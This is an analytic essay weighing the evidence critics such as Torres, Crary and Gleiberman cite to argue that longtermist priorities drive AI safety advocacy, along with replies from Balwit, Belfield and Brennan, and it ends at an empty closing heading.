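# The evidence critics use to show longtermist priorities behind AI safety advocacy

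## Longtermism, AI safety and what the quotations are meant to prove

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. It took shape among Oxford philosophers in the 2000s and 2010s, and many people who held it also helped build AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Critics conclude from this shared history that AI safety advocacy, the public and political side of the work, rests on concern for the far future even where advocates talk about people alive today. Their evidence is a handful of quotations from philosophers and the stated aims of several funders.

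The best-known piece of AI safety advocacy is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published on May 30, 2023. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. Most readers presumably took this as a warning that they and their children might die. The dispute is over whether the people behind such warnings mean that or are mainly concerned about the trillions who would never be born.

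### The terms

William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, describes it in Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022) as a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. An effective altruist with $1,000 to give will compare charities by the lives each saves per dollar and pick the best, even if it works on another continent.

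Longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away, while ordinary calls for long-term thinking concern the coming decades or perhaps the next century, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) explain in *Essays on Longtermism*. A health minister who sets aside money against civilisation-ending pandemics, partly for the sake of people born in the year 5000, is acting as a longtermist would, and can still spend the rest of the budget on hospitals.

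Strong longtermism goes further, claiming that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. A strong longtermist choosing between mosquito nets and pandemic prevention would ask which does more for the next million years, and would let the lives saved this decade decide only if the two were close. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, defends a version of this view for "many situations". *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) states at the outset that it uses plain "longtermism" to mean the strong view, so anyone who quotes a sentence from it in an argument about the weaker view will misreport it.

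An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that could never fall would count even if it killed nobody. A war that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors were able to rebuild.

How bad extinction would be depends on how one values people who would never exist as a result. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, counting everyone who ever lives. On this view, a billion extra happy people make the world better even if no one already alive benefits. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effect on people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create people is no loss. For example, a couple who decide not to have a child deprive no one of anything, however happy the child would have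 been.

Total utilitarianism and person-affecting views both treat the violent death of everyone now alive as a disaster, but only total utilitarianism also counts the loss of the generations who would never be born. Thornley, in *Summary*, a short guide to a paper by Greaves and MacAskill, accepts that on a person-affecting view extinction "would not be so bad", but thinks the far future matters on such views too, since a badly designed superintelligence could fill it with miserable lives. So a longtermist need not be a total utilitarian, though total utilitarianism makes longtermism easier to defend.

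The last term, expected value, is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 people has an expected value of five lives.

Together, these show why the far future can outweigh everything else. Suppose a programme would lower the probability of human extinction by one in a million. About eight billion people are alive, so in expectation it would save 8,000 of them. Greaves and Tarsney give 10^16 as a typical lower-end estimate of the number of future lives, and by that estimate the same programme would save ten billion lives in expectation. They place only about 10^8 of those lives in the next hundred years, which looks too low, since the world has more than 100 million births a year. Something like 10^10 is closer, and the argument still holds with that figure. However, Greaves and Tarsney think this standard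 argument supports only a "minimal" longtermism, which might call for redirecting less than 2% of world GDP towards a few technological risks, including AI.

### How effective altruism came to pay for AI safety

Effective altruists first focused on global poverty. As the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic, recounts in *Selling "longtermism"* (2022), a growing number turned to the survival of humanity and its descendants, and they ranked AI high among the threats. The movement also brought money and people into AI safety. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions, describes Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, as "the donor that started it all". That slightly overstates its role, since the same history starts in 2005, years before Open Philanthropy made a grant for AI safety. But the field depended on it enough that the organisation,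 since renamed Coefficient Giving, published an appeal to other donors in October 2025, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. A smaller fund, listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, and started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, spent years steering talented graduates towards work on AI risk. Other people in the field came from computer science departments, AI companies and government, with no connection to the movement.

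### The charge

Torres (2023) argues in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* that the Center for AI Safety's statement "conceals a secret". According to Torres, the main impetus behind such warnings is a worldview in which the survival of our species is not what ultimately matters, so long as suitable successors go on to fill the cosmos. Torres calls this worldview TESCREAL, an acronym for longtermism and six related ideologies, but allows that not every signatory shares it. Torres (2025), in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, makes a similar accusation against technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. The basic charge is that advocates speak in public of danger to people now alive, while their writings and their funders show that the far future drives their priorities.

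*The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005) uses the term "motte-and-bailey doctrine" for a manoeuvre in which someone advances a bold claim when nobody objects, defends a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the challenger has gone. The name comes from a type of medieval castle, where people lived in the pleasant bailey and retreated to the cramped motte when raiders came. In the AI case, the modest claim would be that AI might kill people alive today, and the bold one would be that preventing this matters above all because of the immense future at stake.

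Torres (2022) has good evidence for something like this, although it concerns the word "longtermism" and not AI. In a 2019 post, MacAskill compared two definitions, roughly the weak and strong views above. MacAskill leaned towards believing the strong view, calling it "probably right", but recommended the weak one as the meaning of the word, partly because the wider public would find it attractive. So public appeal did shape the definition. It is less clear whether that makes the weak view a motte. MacAskill also wrote that longtermists would get most of what they wanted if the public accepted the weak view and acted on it, and someone who would be happy for the public to stop there isn't just retreating to the weak view to avoid criticism of the strong one.

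Two later posts are similarly inconclusive. Scott Alexander, in *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk*, recommended talking about existential risk without mentioning longtermism when the audience comes from outside effective altruism. Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, later argued that people barely care about possibilities even twenty years out, and that the case for taking AI risk seriously should therefore concentrate on the near term. A critic can read this advice as a recipe for concealment, but any sensible campaigner also leads with reasons the listener already accepts. Which description fits depends on whether the speaker believes the near-term argument and thinks it is sufficient by itself, and advice about framing is poor evidence of that. Whether such a practice would be deceptive is a moral question, separate from whether the evidence shows that anyone follows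 it.

### From a quotation to a field

Critics repeatedly cite the same few sources: Nick Bostrom's astronomical-waste argument, about the worthwhile lives lost while the universe's resources go unused; a passage in Nick Beckstead's dissertation on saving lives in rich and poor countries; Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism; the written mandates of funds for improving the long-term future; and Holden Karnofsky's essays on the "most important century".

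To get from a sentence in one of these to a conclusion about AI safety advocacy takes several moves:

1. The text says X.
2. The author believes X.
3. The author's institution acts on X.
4. The field acts on X.

Getting from a quotation to the charge about what a whole field does takes three inferences. Someone who is 80% confident in each should be only about 50% confident in the conclusion if the quotation is the only evidence. There is usually other evidence. For example, a funder's mandate is evidence about an institution whatever its staff privately believe. Greaves and Tarsney point to the website of Longview Philanthropy, which in 2021 listed longtermism first among the organization's core values, though one would still want to see the grants.

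Asking whether a quotation is representative raises three questions, and critics and defenders often answer different ones: whether it is fair to the text, whether it reflects the author's considered view, and whether it shows what motivates people in AI safety. A quotation can be unfair to its text if it drops a condition that the author attached. It can also be faithful to the text and still misrepresent the author's considered view, because philosophers follow arguments to conclusions they don't hold, and because people change their minds. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes this point and suggests that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy and its repugnant thought experiments. Torres had answered a similar complaint earlier in *A Harmful Idea*, a reply to the researcher Avital Balwit: "I am not criticizing Bostrom himself, I am criticizing the view that Bostrom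 articulates". That is a good defence if the aim is to show that a view is dangerous, but it gives up the basis for claims about what motivates Bostrom, let alone a policy analyst in Washington whose salary comes from a longtermist fund.

A quotation can also represent its author accurately but misrepresent the wider field. In *Mob and Bailey*, the forum writer Screwtape describes how this happens when one member of a group says something modest, another says something outrageous, and the listener mistakes them for a single evasive person. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* considers a group in which some members make only the modest claim, others make only the bold one, and a few switch between them. If a consistent moderate protests that "we have always said the modest thing", the accuser will reply that this is just the motte, and will have real links showing that somebody uses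 it that way.

I don't think this excuses movements entirely. Shackel's label applies to doctrines, and several people can share a doctrine. People who publicly endorse one, or pay to promote it, have some duty to say which parts they reject. But many people who work on AI safety never endorsed longtermism, so they don't have that duty.

### Motive, sufficient reason and origin

Even a well-supported finding that "the far future matters to AI safety" could be about motive, sufficient reason, or historical origin. A motive is what actually moves a person to act. A sufficient reason would justify the action by itself, whether or not anyone acts on it. Historical origin is where the idea and the first money came from.

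The invented programme from earlier shows that a donor's motive can differ from a reason that would be sufficient to justify the donation. Thornley reports that the best near-term charities save about 0.025 lives per $100, or $4,000 a life. At that price, saving 8,000 lives costs $32 million. If the programme costs $10 million, a donor who cares only about people now alive has sufficient reason to pay for it. If it costs $1 billion, that donor would do better to buy mosquito nets, and only someone who also counts later generations will think the programme is the better purchase. Yet even someone who funds the programme at $10 million may be motivated entirely by the far future. A longtermist motive is therefore compatible with a strong case based on people now alive, and evidence for one doesn't refute the other.

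The field's origins are weaker evidence of its current motives than either side tends to assume. Torres (2023) says that people such as Bostrom originally developed and popularised the worry that AI could cause our extinction. They did help popularise it, but Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good had raised the prospect of machines escaping human control decades before. People who work in a field now also may not share its founders' motives, just as a hospital founded by nuns may now employ mostly atheists. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives some idea of how far the field has moved. Work on foundations and strategy made up 67% of the events it records for 2005–2013 and 6% by 2024–2026, while technical safety research rose to about 60%. These figures count topics, though, and don't show why people work on them, since an engineer can run experiments on a language model for the sake of people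 who will live a million years from now.

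## The critics' case: which sources they cite and what they conclude

Émile Torres assembled most of the critics' case in two 2021 essays, "The Dangerous Ideas of 'Longtermism' and 'Existential Risk'", published in Current Affairs in July, and "Against Longtermism", published in Aeon in October. Torres knew the field firsthand, having spent several months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

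The first essay is mostly about climate change, which competes with AI for attention. Torres starts with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on existential risk, who told CNBC in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario. Torres considers a cynical explanation, that a man with some $900 million can expect to escape the worst of a hotter world, but thinks the deeper reason is longtermism.

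### How Torres joins the sources

The critics start with Bostrom's population estimates. He calculated that 10^23 biological humans could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and later put the number of possible simulated minds at 10^58. Torres asks the reader to choose between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of those 10^23. That percentage is ten billion people, so a longtermist picks the second. Greaves and MacAskill state the general rule that we can often ignore an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, except to break ties.

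Greaves and MacAskill write that if 10^14 people are still to come, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. The arithmetic is right, since that reduction is 10^-8, and 10^14 multiplied by 10^-8 is a million. Torres imagines the two philosophers choosing between a button that saves a million living people and one that slightly raises the chance that the 10^14 come to exist, and concludes that they would have to flip a coin. With Bostrom's larger numbers, pressing the second button would be better than saving billions of people.

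The Aeon essay adds an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. A US president learns that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. If there are 10^16 lives to come, killing everyone in Germany, about 80 million people, saves ten billion lives in expectation. Torres worries that this calculation provides no basis for forbidding the attack.

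On AI, critics cite *The Precipice* (2020), in which Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. Someone who cares overwhelmingly about existential catastrophes will therefore worry far more about AI than about the climate, however many people climate change kills. Torres adds that Bostrom and Tallinn have a further reason to work on AI first, because they expect a well-designed superintelligence to make the other risks easier to manage. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on AI safety could be worth a trillion lives if 10^24 people are yet to live, compared with Thornley's estimate of 0.025 lives for $100 given to the best near-term charities.

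Critics also point to longtermism's ties to billionaires. Tallinn and Elon Musk gave money to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Peter Thiel gave the keynote at the 2013 Effective Altruism Summit and said a year later that people think too much about climate change and too little about AI. Torres believes longtermism appeals to such people because it excuses them from worrying much about global poverty and lets them see themselves as better people for working on something bigger. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, the New Republic's review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that Thiel, Musk and Tallinn have expressed interest in Bostrom's ideas. In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, Karpf says that Musk and Thiel are using longtermists as "intellectual cover".

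Most of this is a fair account of what follows from total utilitarianism and very large populations. The inference about the billionaires' motives is weaker, because their gifts and conference speeches fit a longtermist motive but also fit vanity, commercial interest or ordinary fear. Tallinn's explanation, which Torres quotes, is that superintelligence could be an existential risk "in the next 10 or 50 years". A parent with no interest in the far future could put AI first for the same reason.

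But Torres's main aim in both essays is to show that longtermism would be dangerous if powerful people acted on it, not to establish anyone's motives. It is enough for this conclusion that the premises have these implications and that powerful people are listening. Torres has no objection to caring equally about people whenever they live, only to counting it as an enormous loss if possible people never come to exist.

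In a 2023 Current Affairs interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres accepts that a number of longtermists give to relieve global poverty, but says the ideology itself values relieving present suffering only as a means to a better far future. Torres says Beckstead drew "the correct conclusion" from longtermist premises when he prioritized saving lives in rich countries. Torres also claims that longtermism arguably motivates a fair amount of the research towards human-level AI, but offers thin evidence for a claim about the motives of thousands of researchers. People in the technology industry told Torres that the ideology is ubiquitous there, and Musk called it a close match to his own philosophy.

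### From longtermism to the race to build AI

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, developed the larger claim more fully in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in 2024. DAIR's page about the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, presents it as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They trace seven ideologies through their shared people, texts and institutions, and list which prominent figures belong to which. One link, which Torres had described in the 2023 interview, is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

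Critics also cite funding, because some donors have supported both AI companies and institutes that warn about what those companies are building. Tallinn, for instance, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic and also gave to such institutes. Gebru and Torres conclude that the two groups belong to one movement, and that it uses the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm its products already do.

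The paper's claim is narrower than its critics and some of its admirers suppose. Globaia, in a simplified guide to the paper, notes that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all of their views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. So we can't infer from the paper what a particular researcher or campaigner believes. The paper also attributes both the race to build general AI and much of the alarm about it to one family of ideas. Perhaps that is right, since many people in both camps hope for a safe superintelligence eventually. But if so, we can't predict from someone's membership in that family whether they will lobby for a pause or seek work at OpenAI.

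Two books published in 2025 brought this case to a general audience. In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, criticizes Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill and argues that the space settlements and digital minds behind the huge population numbers are mostly fantasy. In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue that people who promise utopia and people who warn of doom both feed the hype about AI. Becker's objection would weaken longtermist arguments that rely on 10^58 simulated minds much more than those that count only people on Earth. The charge of hype is harder to make now that AI systems have improved so much.

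### Crary and the opponents of regulation

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary (2023) objects to the whole method of measuring well-being from an impartial "point of view of the universe". In her view, someone who uses this method can count malaria deaths but can't understand the history and institutions that left some people exposed to malaria and others not. She argues that longtermism inherits this limitation from effective altruism and also draws attention away from present suffering. She attributes its success to how well it suits existing economic arrangements and the people who profit from them, and cites grants from the FTX Future Fund and other funders as evidence that the doctrine attracts money.

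Torres attributes longtermists' focus on AI to their arithmetic, but Crary explains it differently. She points out that Ord expects environmental damage to contribute to extinction mainly by causing political instability, and she can't see why the indirect route should make this damage less urgent than a robot takeover. She suspects that longtermists favor AI because it looks like a problem they can tackle with the tools they already have. If she is right, their preference doesn't come from the astronomical numbers, and refuting those numbers might not change it.

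Crary also notes that MacAskill defends the weaker form of longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* and the stronger form in scholarly work with Greaves. This supports the motte-and-bailey charge better than advice about definitions, because the same author makes different claims to different audiences. Still, MacAskill published both under his own name, and an author can reasonably present the general public with the claim that needs fewer assumptions. Crary says her argument applies to both forms, but it applies less well to the weak one. A longtermist who wants to spend 2% of world GDP on reducing technological risks isn't letting future people outweigh everyone else, and need not agree that every extra happy person makes the world better.

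Opponents of AI regulation also cite the funding of AI safety advocacy but draw a very different conclusion from it, and evidence about funding can't show which group of critics is right about regulation. DAIR links to a Politico report on a cryptocurrency tycoon's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that pushes for strict AI safety rules. Gebru and Torres see such gifts as evidence that wealthy ideologues are steering the debate away from the harm that AI does now. Those who want fewer rules treat the same kind of funding as a sign that the demand for regulation is artificial. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators at the expense of start-ups. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems for defined tasks that engineers can test, which would probably constrain developers far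 more than Sacks would accept.

### Gleiberman on what insiders told each other

The most detailed evidence comes from Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), Gleiberman argues that effective altruism has had two messages from the beginning. The public heard about global poverty, while the core of the movement was already focused on existential risk, above all from AI. On this account, longtermism was not a later change of direction, and phrases such as "doing good" and "the world's most pressing problems" suited both messages.

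She spent four years reading effective altruists' online discussions without taking part, and collected over 12,000 texts. The study draws on 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from three forums. The rest come from sources such as the websites of more than 233 organisations, the blogs of about 90 influential members, grant databases and course syllabuses. She used web archives to recover deleted pages and traced grants between organisations. She didn't interview members, because the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches people on speaking to outsiders and she expected them to be less candid in interviews than on their own forums.

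She found that in 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, which asked members to pledge a tenth of their income to fighting poverty, discussed the future 80,000 Hours with a high-school student on a utilitarian forum. Writing under a pseudonym, the leader advised the new organisation to talk about "lives saved" in public, let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk, and direct resources to it if a good opportunity arose. She also found that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, wrote in 2015 that existential risk could not be the public face of effective altruism, because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. Scott Alexander agreed the same year that supporters of AI risk charities "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer, who helped to run a fundraising group called Raising for Effective Giving,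 explained that it prioritised long-term causes but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

Gleiberman connects these remarks to a model the Centre for Effective Altruism published in 2018, which depicted the movement as a marketing funnel with a large audience at the top and a small committed core at the bottom. Poverty and animal welfare brought people in, and some of them moved down towards AI. The movement's 2017 survey described that path, and in 2012 MacAskill had written approvingly of newcomers who joined out of concern for poverty or animals and later turned to existential risk.

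Some insiders objected to this. The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who gave only to an AI safety institute were writing introductions full of poverty examples. Jan Kulveit, who ran a summer programme for gifted teenagers, said the arrangement somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". Later guides advised organisers to mention AI early so that recruits would not feel tricked.

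This is good evidence that some influential people wanted to keep AI risk out of public view, but it is harder to say how many. Gleiberman began with web searches, followed links from there and gave priority to leaders' posts and discussions of how to present the movement. That is a sensible way to find candid remarks, but it can't show how typical they are, and she doesn't count how many writers favoured keeping quiet and how many objected. The agenda wasn't secret in the usual sense. She describes it as "hidden in plain sight", and 80,000 Hours had openly ranked AI and existential risk at the top of its list since 2016. But most people giving to malaria charities presumably never read the forums, so they could still have come away with a false impression.

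A bigger problem for the charge against AI safety advocacy is that the insiders Gleiberman quotes were hiding concern about AI by emphasising malaria nets, whereas advocates are now accused of hiding concern for the far future by emphasising the danger AI poses to living people. Someone who kept quiet about AI in 2015 because it sounded strange might have feared dying from it just as much as someone who signed a public warning in 2023. Alexander himself later recommended talking to outsiders about existential risk. Gleiberman's evidence does make it more plausible that leaders would tailor a message again, so a sceptic can fairly give their public statements less weight. But she has "no doubt" that they sincerely believe they are doing good.

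### What each source is supposed to show

The critics share much of their evidence but don't always use it for the same purpose.

| Source | Who cites it | What they say it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's papers on existential risk | Torres, Crary, Gleiberman | Tiny reductions in existential risk can outweigh billions of present lives; for Gleiberman, the core agenda is older than effective altruism |
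| Beckstead's dissertation | Torres, Crary, Gleiberman | Longtermist reasoning favours saving lives in rich countries; for Gleiberman, a leader worked on existential risk while speaking publicly about poverty |
| Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism | Torres, Crary | Near-term effects are little more than tie-breakers; scholars defend a stronger view than the public hears |
| Ord's *The Precipice* | Torres, Crary | Ranking dangers by existential risk puts AI above climate change |
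| Karnofsky's "most important century" essays | Gleiberman | Leaders reassure recruits that a conclusion can sound like science fiction and still deserve belief |
| Grants and donors | Torres, Crary, Gleiberman, DAIR | The ideas have rich backers and shape institutions |
| Forum posts and recruitment guides | Gleiberman | Some leaders kept AI risk out of public material on purpose |

### The case for reading old texts, and Torres's reply to Balwit

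The method is reasonable because movements choose their public messages for effect. An outsider who wants to know a movement's priorities should therefore look at what members wrote for each other, what newcomers have to read and where the money goes. The Centre for Effective Altruism trains its members in dealing with journalists, which strengthens the case for this approach. Foundational texts can also explain choices that the public message doesn't, such as why a movement that publicly promotes malaria nets also pays for machine learning research.

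Critics tend to quote philosophers' dissertations and organisers' internal memos together. An organiser's advice to colleagues to talk about saving lives and discuss existential risk only with committed members is direct evidence of a plan, whereas a dissertation contains a philosopher's argument from a set of premises.

Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, accused Torres of taking quotations out of context. Torres insisted that the target was a view, not a person. Balwit had pointed out that Bostrom's call to make existential risk "priority number one, two, three, and four" applied to standard utilitarians. Torres answered that restoring this condition changes little, because total utilitarianism underlies the astronomical-waste argument and most of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. Balwit had also complained that Torres read philosophy papers as if they were advice for everyday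 action or policy. Torres replied that the study of existential risk, like climate science, tries to change the world as well as describe it, and that some of its prescriptions had already influenced extremely powerful people.

That comparison is Torres's best answer because it gives a reason to expect theory to affect practice. Torres needs to support it with examples of prescriptions that people have followed. Grants are better evidence of this than Musk's admiration for a book, which doesn't show that he followed any prescription.

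Torres also denied that practical considerations rescue Beckstead's passage, arguing that a theory that implied we should kill babies would be badly wrong even if circumstances always gave us some reason not to. That's a fair objection to a moral theory, but it doesn't show that people who hold the theory neglect the poor. In the same reply, Torres congratulated Beckstead for giving to charities that help the poor.

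Finally, the critics point out that the passages still stand. Torres had suggested that the Centre for Effective Altruism denounce Beckstead's passage on its website, but as far as Torres knew, it had not. Crary reports that Beckstead has since added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first, but that he has not disavowed the reasoning. This is decent evidence that Beckstead still thinks the argument is sound, since he returned to the passage after years of criticism and corrected only how people read it. The Centre's inaction is much weaker evidence that it agrees with him, since organisations rarely denounce single paragraphs in dissertations they didn't publish.

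## The replies: selective quotation, superseded views and mistaken grouping

Defenders of longtermism have replied that critics quote selectively, attack views longtermists have since replaced, and treat people who share one belief as if they shared a whole set. These replies come from different people and are not very consistent with one another.

### Selective quotation

Avital Balwit (2021) wrote *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* because several people outside effective altruism had asked her about Torres's essays and she had nothing good to send them. She mainly objects that Torres cut words that showed whose view a sentence expressed, such as Bostrom's reference to standard utilitarians. She finds the same kind of cut in the quotations from Greaves and MacAskill, and says that Torres took three sentences from Beckstead's 198-page dissertation and ignored what the rest was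 about.

She also complains that Torres reads philosophy papers as policy advice. She jokes that if everyone did that, we would worry about letting philosophy professors near trolleys. Similarly, she says Torres treats Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" and one of the last chapters of Ord's *The Precipice* as plans for the future, while she reads them as speculation meant to inspire.

Balwit's best point is that longtermists mostly ask where the next dollar would do the most good, not how society should divide all its money. This would hold even if every quotation were exact. When she wrote, longtermist causes received roughly $200 million a year, while philanthropists gave $5–9 billion to climate change and governments and companies spent far more. In that context, someone who says "AI before climate change" is giving advice about a small amount of money, and can consistently want the world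 to spend more on both. But this doesn't answer everything the critics quote. Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk has "global priority" in its title. And $200 million a year, though tiny compared with world spending, could pay for much of a field as small as AI safety.

In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres calls Balwit's job at Bostrom's institute a conflict of interest and says she was defending her boss. Torres also suggested that Balwit stood to gain from a forum prize of up to $500, then apologised after learning that the prizes had ended. Her job matters little to the charge of selective quotation, because anyone can compare the quotations with the originals. It matters more when she describes longtermists in general, because she often relies on her personal knowledge of them. For instance, she reports that transhumanism is a fringe view among them and that the community includes Christians,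 leftists and people who reject utilitarianism.

Balwit is sometimes careless with Torres's words too. She says that Torres makes Häggström, who devised the example of the lunatic in Germany, look like an opponent of longtermism, but she also quotes Torres remarking that Häggström usually speaks well of it. A commenter on her post noticed a worse slip, in which Balwit answered a claim that all longtermists are utilitarians, although Torres had written only that they hold a moral view "closely associated with" total utilitarianism.

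Balwit's reply succeeds only if the missing words would change what a fair reader takes from each passage. Even then, it would show that Torres misrepresented the text, not whether the author believes the conclusion, which the exchange doesn't settle. Balwit says that Bostrom isn't a consequentialist, meaning someone who judges actions only by their results, and cites several of his papers. Torres couldn't find Bostrom saying this in those papers and thinks the label matters less than the way he argues. Torres adds that Peter Singer read Bostrom in much the same way in *The Most Good You Can Do*, years before the Aeon essay. Singer is a utilitarian and supports effective altruism, so hostility to the approach can't explain his reading.

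### Superseded views

Haydn Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre that Torres had visited, conceded more. His *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (Belfield, 2021) addresses a short book by Torres and came out before either of the magazine essays. He says that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true". In his view, Bostrom has some unusual ethical commitments and, in his early work, was too fond of showing that his argument held even under absurdly conservative assumptions. But Ord, Greaves and MacAskill have since revised longtermism so that it no longer needs those commitments. Ord, for example, also appeals to virtue and to what we owe past generations.

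Belfield's reply is strongest on the definition of existential risk. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres imagines a world that gives up on more advanced technology, where people live in friendly green communities, everyone has a kitten, and they watch the sunset for the rest of the Earth's history. Torres says that longtermists would have to call this an existential catastrophe. That is true under the disputed Bostrom definition, which counts any future that never reaches technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Ord instead defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential, and proposes a "Long Reflection" in which people would work out what they want before doing anything irreversible. Belfield says that if they then decided to stay on Earth as ordinary humans, longtermists wouldn't necessarily see that as a catastrophe. The revised definition therefore makes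 an important difference, though Ord still thinks that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander much of its potential.

Belfield is less convincing on tiny probabilities. Torres had objected to treating a minute reduction in risk as equal to saving thousands of living people. Belfield answers that the real numbers are much larger, since Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, and good policies, such as robust arms control, might reduce existential risk by 1–10%. However, a donor can only make such a policy more likely. Suppose an arms control regime would cut Ord's one-in-six risk by a tenth, and a $50 million campaign makes the regime one percentage point more likely. The campaign then lowers existential risk by about one in 6,000. That is more than ten thousand times the reduction in Greaves and MacAskill's example, and acting on it is defensible.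 But the donor is still choosing a small chance of preventing a catastrophe over lives that the money could save almost for certain.

Some of Belfield's other answers don't depend on newer moral views. Torres had attacked Bostrom's suggestion that preventing catastrophe might one day require extensive surveillance of everyone. Belfield rejects the policy because he thinks the main dangers come from states and large companies, so spying on individuals would do little good. That judgement about threats is reasonable, but the argument would no longer apply if individuals could easily build weapons that might end civilisation. He would then have to rely on moral limits that many critics doubt longtermists accept. Bostrom published the paper in 2019, a year before *The Precipice*, so the suggestion isn't one of his early views either.

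The old views are superseded only if people in the field now rely on the newer ones and the change affects what they recommend. Belfield shows that better versions exist, which is evidence about Ord but not about Bostrom, and only indirectly about people who work on AI. The priorities barely changed, since Bostrom and Ord both put AI at or near the top. A defender can say that several moral views support the same conclusion, as a Kantian and a utilitarian both oppose murder. A critic may suspect that longtermists settled on the conclusion first and found more respectable premises later. By the time of *A Harmful Idea*, Torres was also explicitly criticising recent work by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill, so pointing to their work no longer answers the whole case.

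### Mistaken grouping

Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk in 2024, accepts much of what Gebru and Torres say about Silicon Valley's shared ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause on AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for deaths. But both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future and that our descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about almost everything, including elections and the right to criticise those in power. TESCREAL can give outsiders the name they need for this common ground.

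Brennan objects that Torres attributes the assumptions behind a conversation to everyone taking part in it. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing but have no interest in transhumanism. Another may fear AI but deny that a huge population of worse-off people could be better than a small, happy one.

Torres denies ever claiming that everyone associated with one of the seven ideologies holds the other six, and says that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists. That doesn't quite answer Brennan, whose example was someone who does worry about AI.

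*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, makes the same kind of grouping. It describes researchers in alignment, interpretability, evaluation and governance as one community with a shared commitment to "long-term and catastrophic risk". Then, following Gebru and Torres, it says that the seven ideologies "undergird the AI safety movement" and connects them with total utilitarianism. An engineer who tests models for a government institute would belong to this community but might never have thought about total utilitarianism. The phrase about risk also combines two different concerns, because a catastrophe next year wouldn't be a long-term risk.

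Some of Torres's own testimony supports Brennan. Torres reports knowing many people in effective altruism, some at its leading institutes, who find longtermism "atrocious" but keep quiet because they fear losing funding. Torres says staff at Bostrom's institute are sometimes surprised to discover what he has written. Torres also doesn't regard the Cambridge centre as a longtermist organisation, because too many sceptics work there. If this is true, Bostrom's papers are a poor guide to what people in the field believe.

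Longtermists may still run the institutions, and their money may keep dissenters quiet. *Getting it right*, the philosopher David Thorstad's (2026) series on what effective altruists do admirably, includes a part on criticism. His view deserves some weight because he is a prominent critic of longtermism, but an established academic risks less by speaking up than a junior researcher who needs a grant. Brennan and Torres may both be right, Brennan about most of the people and Torres about the institutions.

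Brennan's reply is about the wider field, so it needs evidence of how many people there hold only some of these beliefs. The essay gives plausible examples but no count.

### Can all of these replies be right?

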